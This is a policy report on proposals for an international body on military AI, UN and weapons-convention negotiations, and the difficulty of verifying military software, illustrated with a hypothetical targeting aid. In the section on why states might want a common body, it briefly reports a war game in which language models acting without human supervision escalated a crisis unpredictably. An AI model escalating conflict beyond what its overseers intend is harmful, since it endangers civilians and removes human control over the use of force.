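# International bodies for military AI: expertise, norms, standards, assurance and auditing

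## What could an international body on military AI do?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from ordering spare parts to picking out targets. Governments have begun to discuss how to govern that use, but no intergovernmental organisation is responsible for overseeing it, as there is for nuclear energy, chemical weapons and civil aviation. Proposals for such a body differ on which of five jobs it should do: building shared expertise, spreading norms, writing technical standards, giving assurance that systems work as claimed, and auditing states.

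### Military AI and autonomous weapons

AI in the military domain means any use of AI by armed forces. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists command and control, intelligence, autonomy in drones and cyber operations, logistics, training, and general support work. Some of these uses date back to the late 1980s, when the US military developed a program for planning the movement of people and supplies, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a December 2025 report by a Harvard study group. Uses closer to the fighting came later. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to recognise and classify targets in battlefield data, and Israel has since used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to process satellite images,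 drone footage and intercepted communications for targeting.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are one part of military AI, and states still disagree about which weapons the term covers. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because a looser definition might include guided missiles. Most other states in the Geneva talks regard identifying a target as part of selecting it.

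For about a decade, diplomats discussing military AI focused almost entirely on autonomous weapons. This left out decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend options, such as targets, to a human who decides. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly widened the subject to include "systems that support military operations" in its resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. It is still unclear exactly what counts as military AI. Some countries use their armed forces for border control, policing and disaster relief, as Persi Paoli and colleagues point out, so the same surveillance program may be military in one country and civilian in another.

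In a hypothetical case, an army buys a program called Sextant from a private contractor. Sextant combines drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted phone signals to give a commander a ranked list of suspected rocket launchers, each with a confidence score. The commander approves or rejects each entry before anyone fires. This makes Sextant a decision-support system, so talks limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it.

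Sextant could still do a great deal of harm. Its developers trained it on desert footage, and the army now flies it over farmland, where irrigation pipes on trailers look much like launch tubes. In the desert, nine in ten of the targets that Sextant scored at 90% were real launchers. Over farmland perhaps six in ten are, but the screen still shows 90%. A commander with forty recommendations and twenty minutes has thirty seconds for each, and will probably approve most of them. Specialists call this automation bias, meaning undue reliance on a machine's advice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Lushenko, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the effects of AI on military decision-making as understudied.

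### Why states might want a common body

In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan. India called the launch an accident and nobody died, but for a time people feared that Pakistan would retaliate. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) discusses this episode alongside the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when the officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a warning of five incoming American missiles. AI caused neither event, but *Time to Act* warns that using AI in targeting, early warning and decision support might make such close calls more common, because these systems can behave unexpectedly in situations that nobody thought to test.

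Speed makes it harder to recover from an error. The Belfer Center group expects autonomous weapons to cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from minutes to seconds, which leaves officers less time to check whether the detection was wrong. The group also cites a Stanford war game in which language models acting without human supervision escalated unpredictably. This evidence is weaker, because the game dates from 2024 and simulated a crisis with no officers involved. It gives a reason for caution but no estimate of how often a real crisis would escalate out of control. The general point does not depend on the war game. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* argues that even rivals benefit when military technology works as expected, because that helps them avoid escalation neither intended.

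Knowledge of the subject also varies widely among states. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 that had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject. A small state can now license a commercial model instead of building its own, and may end up with a system that nobody in its defence ministry can evaluate. In a June 2026 paper, NPSGlobal therefore centres its agenda for military AI on a state's practical ability to know and assess what it acquires.

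States also fear that if they show restraint, their rivals will not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has called this a "prisoner's dilemma" (Newswav, *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*). In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other chooses, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. A state that slows its own program to test it properly may give an advantage to an enemy that does not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same argument about the most advanced AI in general, and concludes that checks on compliance could be crucial to any agreement.

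A body that gave states reliable information about one another would ease that fear. But Wallin and Reddie note that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that demand much transparency about their capabilities, so they least want to share the information that would help most. Each of the five functions involves a different trade-off between reassuring other states and keeping capabilities secret.

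### The five functions

A body for **expertise** gathers knowledge and makes it available to all its members. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert group that the Dutch government launched, recommends a similar arrangement, in which a network of specialists with a central hub would maintain trusted repositories and watch for new developments. For Sextant, such a body would explain to every defence ministry how image recognition fails in unfamiliar terrain, without seeing Sextant itself.

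**Norm diffusion** is the spread of shared expectations about proper conduct from some states to others, without binding law. Persi Paoli and colleagues would start with core principles that states could agree to through a UN platform and later develop into voluntary norms. One such norm might be that a commander using a program like Sextant must have enough time and information to reject its recommendations.

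A **standard** is a written technical or procedural specification for assessing a system or an organisation. The Belfer Center group wants international standards for testing military AI. Wallin and Reddie would build on existing bodies. They point to a joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, that already publishes procedures for assessing machine-learning performance. For Sextant, a standard would specify how to check whether a score of 90% is accurate, and would require the test terrain to resemble the place of use.

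**Assurance** is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system or process has its claimed properties. A body could run tests itself, approve laboratories to run them, or review the evidence that a state submits. The policy brief *Trust by Design?* calls for "testable properties, enforceable processes and accountable actors", but concedes that states have no ready-made model to adopt. For Sextant, assurance would be a statement, supported by evidence, of how often its 90% targets over farmland turn out to be launchers.

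In an **audit**, an independent party with agreed access examines whether conduct or systems meet a stated requirement, which must be agreed beforehand. Auditors of Sextant might read its logs to see whether commanders had weighed each recommendation or had approved forty in a row without doing so. Audits are one means of verification, the broader work of gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps a commitment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for several parties to verify military systems together, instead of the self-checking that current AI commitments rely on. It proposes limits on computing power as something these parties could measure, but presents the link between computing power and military risk only as a hypothesis.

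| Function | What the body would produce | What states would have to reveal | Power over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Assessments, training, a library of known failures | Little beyond public research and incidents they choose to report | None, apart from the standing of its experts |
| Norm diffusion | Principles, model policies, comparisons between countries | National policies and positions | Praise and criticism |
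| Standards | Specifications and test methods | Engineering experience, but no particular system | Indirect, where buyers write the standard into contracts |
| Assurance | Test results, certificates, reviews of a state's evidence | Evidence about a particular system and its limits | Refusal or withdrawal of a certificate |
| Auditing | Findings on whether a state met a requirement | Records, staff or sites, within agreed access | A public or confidential finding of breach, on which other states may act |

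Demands on states generally increase from expertise through norms, standards and assurance to auditing, but there are exceptions. An expert body that collected frank reports of accidents would need more from a defence ministry than a committee drafting a test method would. Norms can be very difficult for a government politically, even if they reveal nothing technical. Standards can change what contractors build, through purchasing rules, even if no state discloses any of its systems.

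Assurance can require less disclosure than its place in the table suggests. AI companies publish research on safety testing while keeping their models and training data private, and Wallin and Reddie think states could similarly share assurance methods without revealing the engineering that gives a weapon its advantage. However, a neighbouring state that learns how an army tests its software has grounds for trusting the method but still doesn't know how Sextant scored.

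Audits vary even more. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, as published by the trade outlet Defense and Munitions, asks each state to make its systems "auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Such an audit reveals nothing to other countries. An international audit could also be limited to confirming that a testing office exists and that someone signs its reports, which would expose less than a technical trial of one program. Working out what outsiders could reliably check is a separate problem.

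### Earlier classifications, and the exclusion of military uses

Writers on AI governance were classifying possible institutions before military AI drew much attention, and their categories do not exactly match the five functions. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* describes four models that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023: a commission to assess the most advanced AI, an organisation to govern it, a collaborative to widen access to it, and a joint project for safety research. The first resembles the expertise function, and the second combines norms, standards and monitoring. Maas's *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) uses the seven models from a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos. Their purposes include building scientific consensus, setting norms, enforcing restrictions, conducting joint research and sharing benefits.

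Both lists are about advanced AI and cover military uses only marginally. Nabil criticizes the four-model scheme for paying too little attention to arms control, but accepts that it could help within a single field such as the laws of war. Later reviews limited their scope in similar ways. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and deliberately excluded articles that argue for extending existing agreements to AI-enabled weapons or military decision support.

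The European Commission's original proposal for the EU's AI Act exempted systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" (ECNL, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, 2022). The final Article 2(3), quoted by the legal forum Verfassungsblog, is wider. It exempts systems "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and it applies to private firms as well as public bodies. The word "exclusively" still limits the exemption, so a contractor that also sold Sextant's image-recognition software to farmers could not claim it for those sales.

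The legislators gave their reasons for excluding military systems from the EU AI Act in Recital 24, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. They cited Article 4(2) of the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and called public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military systems. That may well be legally correct, but in practice it leaves the matter to international law when there is, in the Belfer Center group's words, "no global agreement regulating military applications of AI".

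UN diplomats tightened the exclusion of military AI as they drafted the mandate for two new institutions, a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. In the UN General Assembly's second revised draft (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" appeared only in a description of an earlier agreement. The third revised draft (UN General Assembly, 2025) added that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The final text of August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), extends the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The limit is in the preamble and is not repeated in the paragraphs that assign the panel its tasks, but the wording leaves little room for a study of military AI. The 2024 resolution on military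 AI likewise excludes civilian AI.

Nabil argues that the UN should begin with civilian AI because the major military powers disagree sharply about weapons, and success on less contentious subjects would build the capacity and reputation it needs for harder ones. The weakness of separating civilian from military AI is that both can use the same technology. Wallin and Reddie expect armed forces to adapt commercial tools more often than they build their own, so a civilian panel may study a model that is used in a targeting program but have no mandate to examine that use.

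Fewer proposals are written specifically for military AI, and most are at the less demanding end of the table. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a paper for the UN's disarmament office, Unal and Richard (2024) compare three routes: existing UN disarmament forums, a new UN agency, and arrangements outside the UN. They consider the three compatible, and doubt that discussions about a new agency would cover everything armed forces do with AI. GC REAIM recommends a permanent dialogue alongside its expert network. The dialogue would grow out of a yearly summit and might later be housed in an existing secretariat or the UN system. The commission also wants its network to work closely with the new scientific panel. Under the panel's present mandate, the two could cooperate on how image recognition fails in general, but the panel could not examine what happens when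 an army relies on it to choose targets.

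## How far have states got in their talks on military AI?

States are still mostly exchanging views on military AI as a whole. They have got further on autonomous weapons, where they share some principles and are working on the text of an instrument, though they have not decided whether it would be legally binding. None of these talks has yet led states to let outsiders check what their armed forces do with AI.

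### Four levels of maturity

An auditor needs a requirement to audit against, and a standards committee needs some idea of what its members want. The maturity of states' deliberations therefore limits what a body could do for them. Four levels are enough to sort the existing processes:

1. Exchange of views. States set out their positions, and a chair or secretariat writes a summary that commits nobody.
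2. Shared principles. States jointly adopt general statements about proper conduct, which leave a lot of room for interpretation.
3. Specific rules. States agree on what they must or must not do, precisely enough that an informed observer could recognise a breach.
4. Acceptance of checks. States agree that someone else may gather evidence on whether they keep the rules.

In the example of the targeting program Sextant, states at the second level might agree that commanders must use their own judgment when they rely on such programs. A specific rule would require the army to test Sextant over terrain like the farmland where it will fly, and to keep the results. At the fourth level, the army would let an outsider read those results.

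The levels describe what states have agreed, whether or not it is legally binding. A voluntary code can be much more specific than a treaty. States can also take the steps out of order. For example, two rivals might set up a contact line for accidents with autonomous drones, which is a confidence-building measure, long before they agree on any rule about the drones. Placing a process on the scale therefore takes judgment. The best evidence is what states have adopted together, since speeches by individual states tend to be more ambitious.

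### The General Assembly resolutions

The UN General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Netherlands and South Korea put a draft resolution to the First Committee, where all member states debate disarmament and security before the full Assembly votes. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records 165 votes in favour, including the United States, and six abstentions, with only Russia and North Korea against. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 79/239, in which it encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect their views.

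UN Secretary-General António Guterres published the results in June 2025 as *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (document A/80/78). He received views from member states and 18 other contributors, including the Red Cross, companies and researchers. States hoped AI would make military operations faster and more precise, with fewer errors than humans make. They worried about hasty decisions, accidental escalation, loss of human control and a widening technological gap between countries. Bruun and colleagues count eleven priorities for future dialogue in the report, from agreeing on definitions to making private companies comply with international law. The length of this list suggests that states have not yet decided what the talks are for. Guterres recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" to take the subject further.

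The same two sponsors introduced another draft resolution in 2025, with 66 co-sponsors. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegation argued that the technology was changing military capabilities and global security so fast that states had to stay engaged. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the First Committee approved the draft on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December by 167 votes to 5, also with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

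Despite that support, states agreed in resolution 80/58 only to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all member and observer states, international organisations, academics, companies and campaigners. According to the paragraphs of the resolution that UNODA reproduces, the office would then write a "factual summary" for the First Committee. States would not negotiate conclusions of their own, so the exercise belongs at the first level.

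On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third text by the same sponsors, with the support of 171 states. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, an article on the South Korean government's website, reports that the text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. This goes beyond a single three-day meeting if the dialogue has a regular schedule and an agenda. It is still only a commitment to talk, and will stay at the first level until states use it to agree on something. Final adoption is up to the full Assembly, where the 2025 vote added only one supporter to the committee's total.

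The UN Security Council also debated AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. South Korea convened the latest debate without seeking a decision, so the Council belongs at the first level too.

### The informal exchanges of June 2026

The exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN gathering devoted to military AI as a whole, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Experts described current uses, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. The United States did not attend. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, three participants from campaign groups, report strong attendance from governments in every region, but say that Israel and most of the large technology companies in the military market took no active part.

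Over thirteen sessions, participants moved from discussing what "AI in the military domain" means to discussing nuclear, cyber, chemical and biological risks. Joris and colleagues say the organisers set aside a single hour for existing and emerging proposals on norms. Participants' ideas ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanging information or a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and by the end states generally agreed only that they should meet again.

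Participants also disagreed about how much they could borrow from work outside military AI. Giacomo Persi Paoli, of the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that states should build on their existing frameworks for AI in general. Joris and colleagues agree, and complain that delegations treated military AI as a separate subject and said little about human rights law or the companies that supply the systems. The three work for rights organisations, so their complaint about human rights law is to be expected. Their complaint about suppliers is harder to dismiss, because a government that relies on a commercial model needs the supplier's help to carry out some commitments about how the model works.

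States agreed more on procedure. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that most wanted a permanent UN process open to everyone, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. "Open-ended" means that any UN member may join. Such a group usually meets over several years under a General Assembly mandate, then reports back with recommendations. Several states said it should focus on a few topics, such as confidence-building measures or ways to design responsible systems, because a group covering all of military AI might never finish.

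Two practical objections held back plans for a new working group. Small delegations already struggle to keep up with UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber operations and outer space. The second objection was timing. The First Committee would meet in October, a month before the parties to a separate weapons convention decided the future of their own talks on autonomous weapons. Launching a new group in October might duplicate those talks, but waiting for November could delay it by a year. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to use the months in between to consider follow-up steps. The committee then adopted a "structured dialogue". If it has no mandate to produce recommendations, supporters of a working group will have got less than they asked for.

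### The separate talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1981 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, and 128 states are parties to it. In 2016 the parties set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. By 2019 the group's members had accepted that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons. They had also accepted that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

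States have been much slower to turn principles into rules. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the experts could discuss what an agreement might contain without first settling whether it would be a treaty. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put the results into a "rolling text" that he updated after each round. Support grew for a two-tier structure, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. States still disagree on which weapons belong in which tier.

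Much of the argument is about single words, such as "lethal". In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it in the description of the weapons. Most other states wanted it removed, because a government might otherwise argue that a machine built to wound people or wreck equipment fell outside the rules. The Red Cross suggested keeping the word but adding that a weapon still counts if its use does not result in death. Israel and the United States were among those that initially supported the idea.

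States disagreed more deeply over the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most endorsed it as a description of what humans should contribute. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross think the law of war already implicitly requires such control. The United States considers it useful guidance for obeying the law, but not a legal requirement in itself. India and Israel asked whether it would apply at every stage, from design to use. The phrase works as a principle even though states read it differently, but an outside examiner would not know what to look for.

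The group finished a text before its mandate ran out. On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that the 128 parties had agreed on a document defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Dutch government called it a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Campaigners accused leading countries of stalling.

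At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules. The proposal failed, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked it. On 21 November, a day after the scheduled close, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts now have two more years to develop an instrument, whose legal form is still undecided. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Guterres had wanted negotiations towards an agreement to begin in 2026.

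Both descriptions are defensible. Elaborating an accord goes further than listing its possible elements, and states now have an agreed description of the weapons to work from. But after more than a decade of talks, no state has any new obligations. The group is past the second level and working towards the third.

### What the main powers want, and why

The United States supported the first resolution on military AI but voted against the second in 2025, saying it risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". It objected on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that the UN should not decide the future of AI. Bruun and colleagues attribute a similar US switch on autonomous weapons partly to the change of administration and partly to wider geopolitical tension. The United States has also suspended its own Political Declaration on military AI, despite considerable interest from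 like-minded states. According to Just Security, the current administration would almost certainly stay out of any UN process on military AI.

Russia also opposed the resolutions, but it came to Geneva with a working paper. It said it could accept a multilateral dialogue that was based on consensus, open to all and included every major power. The dialogue cannot include every major power while the United States stays away. Russia also called the REAIM summits on responsible military AI a "destructive" attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions. The organisers have not invited Russia to those summits because of its invasion of Ukraine.

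Russia proposed holding talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all member states that makes recommendations and does not negotiate binding agreements. Its discussions are consensus-based, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Session, Disarmament Commission Approves by Consensus Draft Reports to General Assembly* (2025). The commission might suit an early stage of talks because it already exists and, in Russia's view, could agree on practical guiding principles. But earlier in 2026 the United States had refused to let emerging technologies onto the commission's agenda, so it could meet only informally to discuss its working methods. Just Security suspects that Russia chose the commission to appear constructive while backing a forum it knew the United States would probably block.

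China voted for resolution 80/58, attended the exchanges and supports a new UN process. At the exchanges, it accused the United States, which did not attend, of weak oversight of its AI companies. China's position on autonomous weapons is less clear. It says it favours a binding instrument, but it abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution on these weapons and wants to keep the word "lethal". These positions are consistent if China would accept a ban on a narrow class of weapons. Just Security expects China to be wary of anything that would quickly constrain its current military advantages.

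China also has an interest in UN talks on AI that has little to do with restraint, because they would give it another place to argue against technological barriers. It sponsors a separate resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, which the full Assembly adopted again in its 2026 session. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Korean-language report by Chinese state media, quotes the foreign ministry as saying that building such barriers goes against what people want.

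The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are more numerous and varied than the seven that proposed negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 parties to the convention, including France, Germany, Pakistan and Nigeria, that they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the rolling text. They left open whether it should be binding. They argue that rules would protect civilians and will be harder to agree on once many armies own such weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained in November that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Opponents reply that existing law is enough and that experts should keep clarifying how it applies.

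### Consensus or majority

The weapons convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement by objecting. The General Assembly makes most decisions by simple majority. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", and the resolutions on military AI would have easily met that threshold too. But such resolutions are recommendations, and a state that votes against one has no duty to follow it.

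This explains why many of the major military powers want to keep autonomous weapons in the convention, where they can shape the language and still block any outcome that would harm their interests. It also explains why states that are tired of waiting turn to the Assembly. In May 2025, 96 states took part in the Assembly's two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Several welcomed the chance to discuss police use and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, which states tend not to discuss in Geneva. But most still preferred the convention for the time being.

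If consensus keeps failing, supporters of a treaty could write one without the states that object. States did this outside the UN for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty can be strict because only willing states negotiate it. But China, Russia and the United States have never joined the mine ban, and by December 2025 several of its members reportedly intended to withdraw. Members of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would risk giving up weapons that their most likely opponents keep.

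An article in Just Security suggests a compromise for military AI in which the UN General Assembly would create a working group by majority vote, but the group would need consensus for any outcome. The United States and Russia might then find it safer to join, since neither could be outvoted on substance. The group could work for exchanging information or agreeing on broad principles. It would probably fail to agree on specific rules because any state could block them, which is also why talks on such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have taken so long.

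### What the vote counts leave out

Support for the Dutch and South Korean text in the First Committee rose from 165 states in 2024 to 166 in 2025 and 171 in 2026. Over the same period the United States, the world's leading military power, went from voting yes to voting no, and then stayed away from the meeting that the resolution had set up. Each state has one vote, however many military AI programs it has, so the count measures how widely states want the subject discussed but is little guide to whether the armed forces with such programs would accept limits.

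Another vote in December 2025 is a better test, because the text contained a demand. In a resolution proposed by Mexico on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, the Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over those systems. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, on the same day that 167 states supported the general resolution on military AI. France and Britain, which had co-sponsored the general resolution, joined Russia and the United States in opposing this one. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will's bulletin, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, treats the opposition and abstentions of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies as a sign of grave danger.

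The drop in support may reflect the old dispute over nuclear disarmament more than any view about AI, so it may not show that states reject texts that make demands of them. A resolution promoting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons received 119 yes votes that day, almost the same number. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from an Indian think tank, also points to the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as a limit on the resolution. By contrast, 164 states voted for the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which looked ahead to "future negotiations", and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives almost the same figure for its successor. The prospect of negotiations does not seem to deter many governments, at least while nobody has settled what they would negotiate.

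It is more informative to give each process a level and then name the powers that have kept out of it or resisted it.

| Process | Level | Evidence | Powers outside or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | 1 | Views collected, three days of exchanges, then a "structured dialogue" | Russia, the United States and Israel voted no in 2025 |
| Informal exchanges in Geneva | 1 | Agreement only on further talks | The United States was absent; Israel was not active |
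| Security Council debates | 1 | Speeches, no decisions | None, but nothing to oppose |
| Disarmament Commission | Below 1 in 2026 | No formal session on emerging technologies | The United States blocked the agenda item |
| Weapons convention's expert group | 2, working towards 3 | Agreed principles, a definition, two more years to develop an instrument | None outside, but each can block; Russia did in November |
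| REAIM summits and the US-led declaration | 2, among participants | Voluntary principles | Russia is not invited; the United States has suspended its declaration |
| Resolution on AI in nuclear command | A demand that most of its addressees reject | 118 votes in favour | Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted no |

The weapons convention ranks highest and has the fullest attendance, partly because its subject is narrower and it has had far longer to deal with it. Its consensus rule probably matters too, since it lets the major powers take part without much risk. But any such ranking counts a state as participating even when it uses its veto to block progress. Russia did more to slow rules on autonomous weapons by attending the convention in November than the United States did to slow discussion of military AI by staying away in June.

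A government that is absent from a UN meeting may still cooperate in ways that don't give other states a vote on its weapons. The United States is one of five nuclear powers that have funded a new centre on AI and security at the UN's disarmament research institute, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute's director, Robin Geiss, also pointed to a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security.

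## What can outsiders check about a military's AI?

Outsiders can check a fair amount about the rules, staff and equipment behind a military's AI, and they could probably detect very large computing projects. But they can check very little about the software inside a particular drone or targeting program. Verification has so far been a minor issue in the debate on autonomous weapons. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, finds that striking, because it was a major dispute in earlier arms control, including when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Verification will matter more if states move from principles to rules, because each will want to know whether its rivals follow them.

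### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure, but there is no comparable test for AI yet. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads.

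The same drone can attack under a person's remote control or under its own computer's control, and the only difference may be the software. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that lethal autonomy might be just a setting on a weapon that normally has a human operator. Manufacturers are also separating software from aircraft. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*, Collins Aerospace flew its Sidekick autonomy software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A drone for four hours in February 2026, using a shared software architecture. An inspector examining such an aircraft would learn little about the software it might run a month later.

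Access to the code would be of limited help. Altmann expects armed forces to reject software inspections as much too intrusive, and notes that an army could upload a modified version soon after the inspectors left. Even an unmodified program may be hard to judge, because a trained neural network consists largely of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Researchers are trying to work out what such networks compute, but cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

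### The trade-off between transparency and security

States seldom let inspectors see everything, though doing so could in principle solve this problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain the reason in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors need enough access to show that a state is complying, but the same access may help the other side attack it. If no level of access is both enough to show compliance and safe for the inspected state, the two states will not reach a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

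Their model has one state that can arm in secret and another that watches it. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, G is the gain from having the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the cheating state could lose. S is the surplus the deal creates, which the cheating state forfeits if the arming succeeds and becomes known, or if the other state detects the attempt first. τ is the probability of that detection, and δ discounts future payoffs.

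Suppose λ is 0.2, G is 100, k is 5, S is 40, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The temptation is 15, and the watching state needs at least a 22% chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If its satellites and spies give it only a 10% chance, it needs inspections. But the other state will refuse them if the access needed to raise that chance to 22% would also show the watching state where to strike.

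Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which states could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered only weapons that each could monitor on its own.

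Some technologies make it harder to check a military without exposing its secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. States failed to agree on limits for almost every technology that had both problems, including drones and cyber weapons. Military AI seems to have both too, since armies adapt commercial models and use them for everything from logistics to targeting. States can still agree on rules without any checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulated had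 no oversight.

### Policies, legal reviews, staff and tests

Published policies are the easiest evidence to gather. They show what a government is willing to defend in public, and Kallenborn treats them as clues to whether an accusation of autonomous attack is plausible. But they don't show whether soldiers follow them or whether a secret order overrides them.

Legal reviews deal more directly with particular systems. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, member states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. They do not have to publish the results, so an outsider would need the state's permission to read them. The file could show that lawyers examined a system before it entered service and what evidence they had, but not whether the army still uses the version they examined. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called such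 reviews vital in a report for the early Geneva talks, but also identified limits to what they can ensure for weapons with autonomous features. The army might have no review file for the targeting program Sextant, because it could argue that software that only recommends targets is not a weapon.

Staffing is harder to fake on paper, because an army that relies on AI has to train people to use it. Inspectors could compare course materials, personnel lists and interviews to see whether commanders had learned about automation bias. Foreign intelligence services could collect some of this evidence without permission. Altmann suggests that if a swarm attacks in so many independent groups that controlling them all would take an unrealistic number of operators, investigators should ask whether anyone was controlling them. However, a training certificate proves only that a commander took the course,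 not how that commander acts with twenty minutes to consider forty recommendations.

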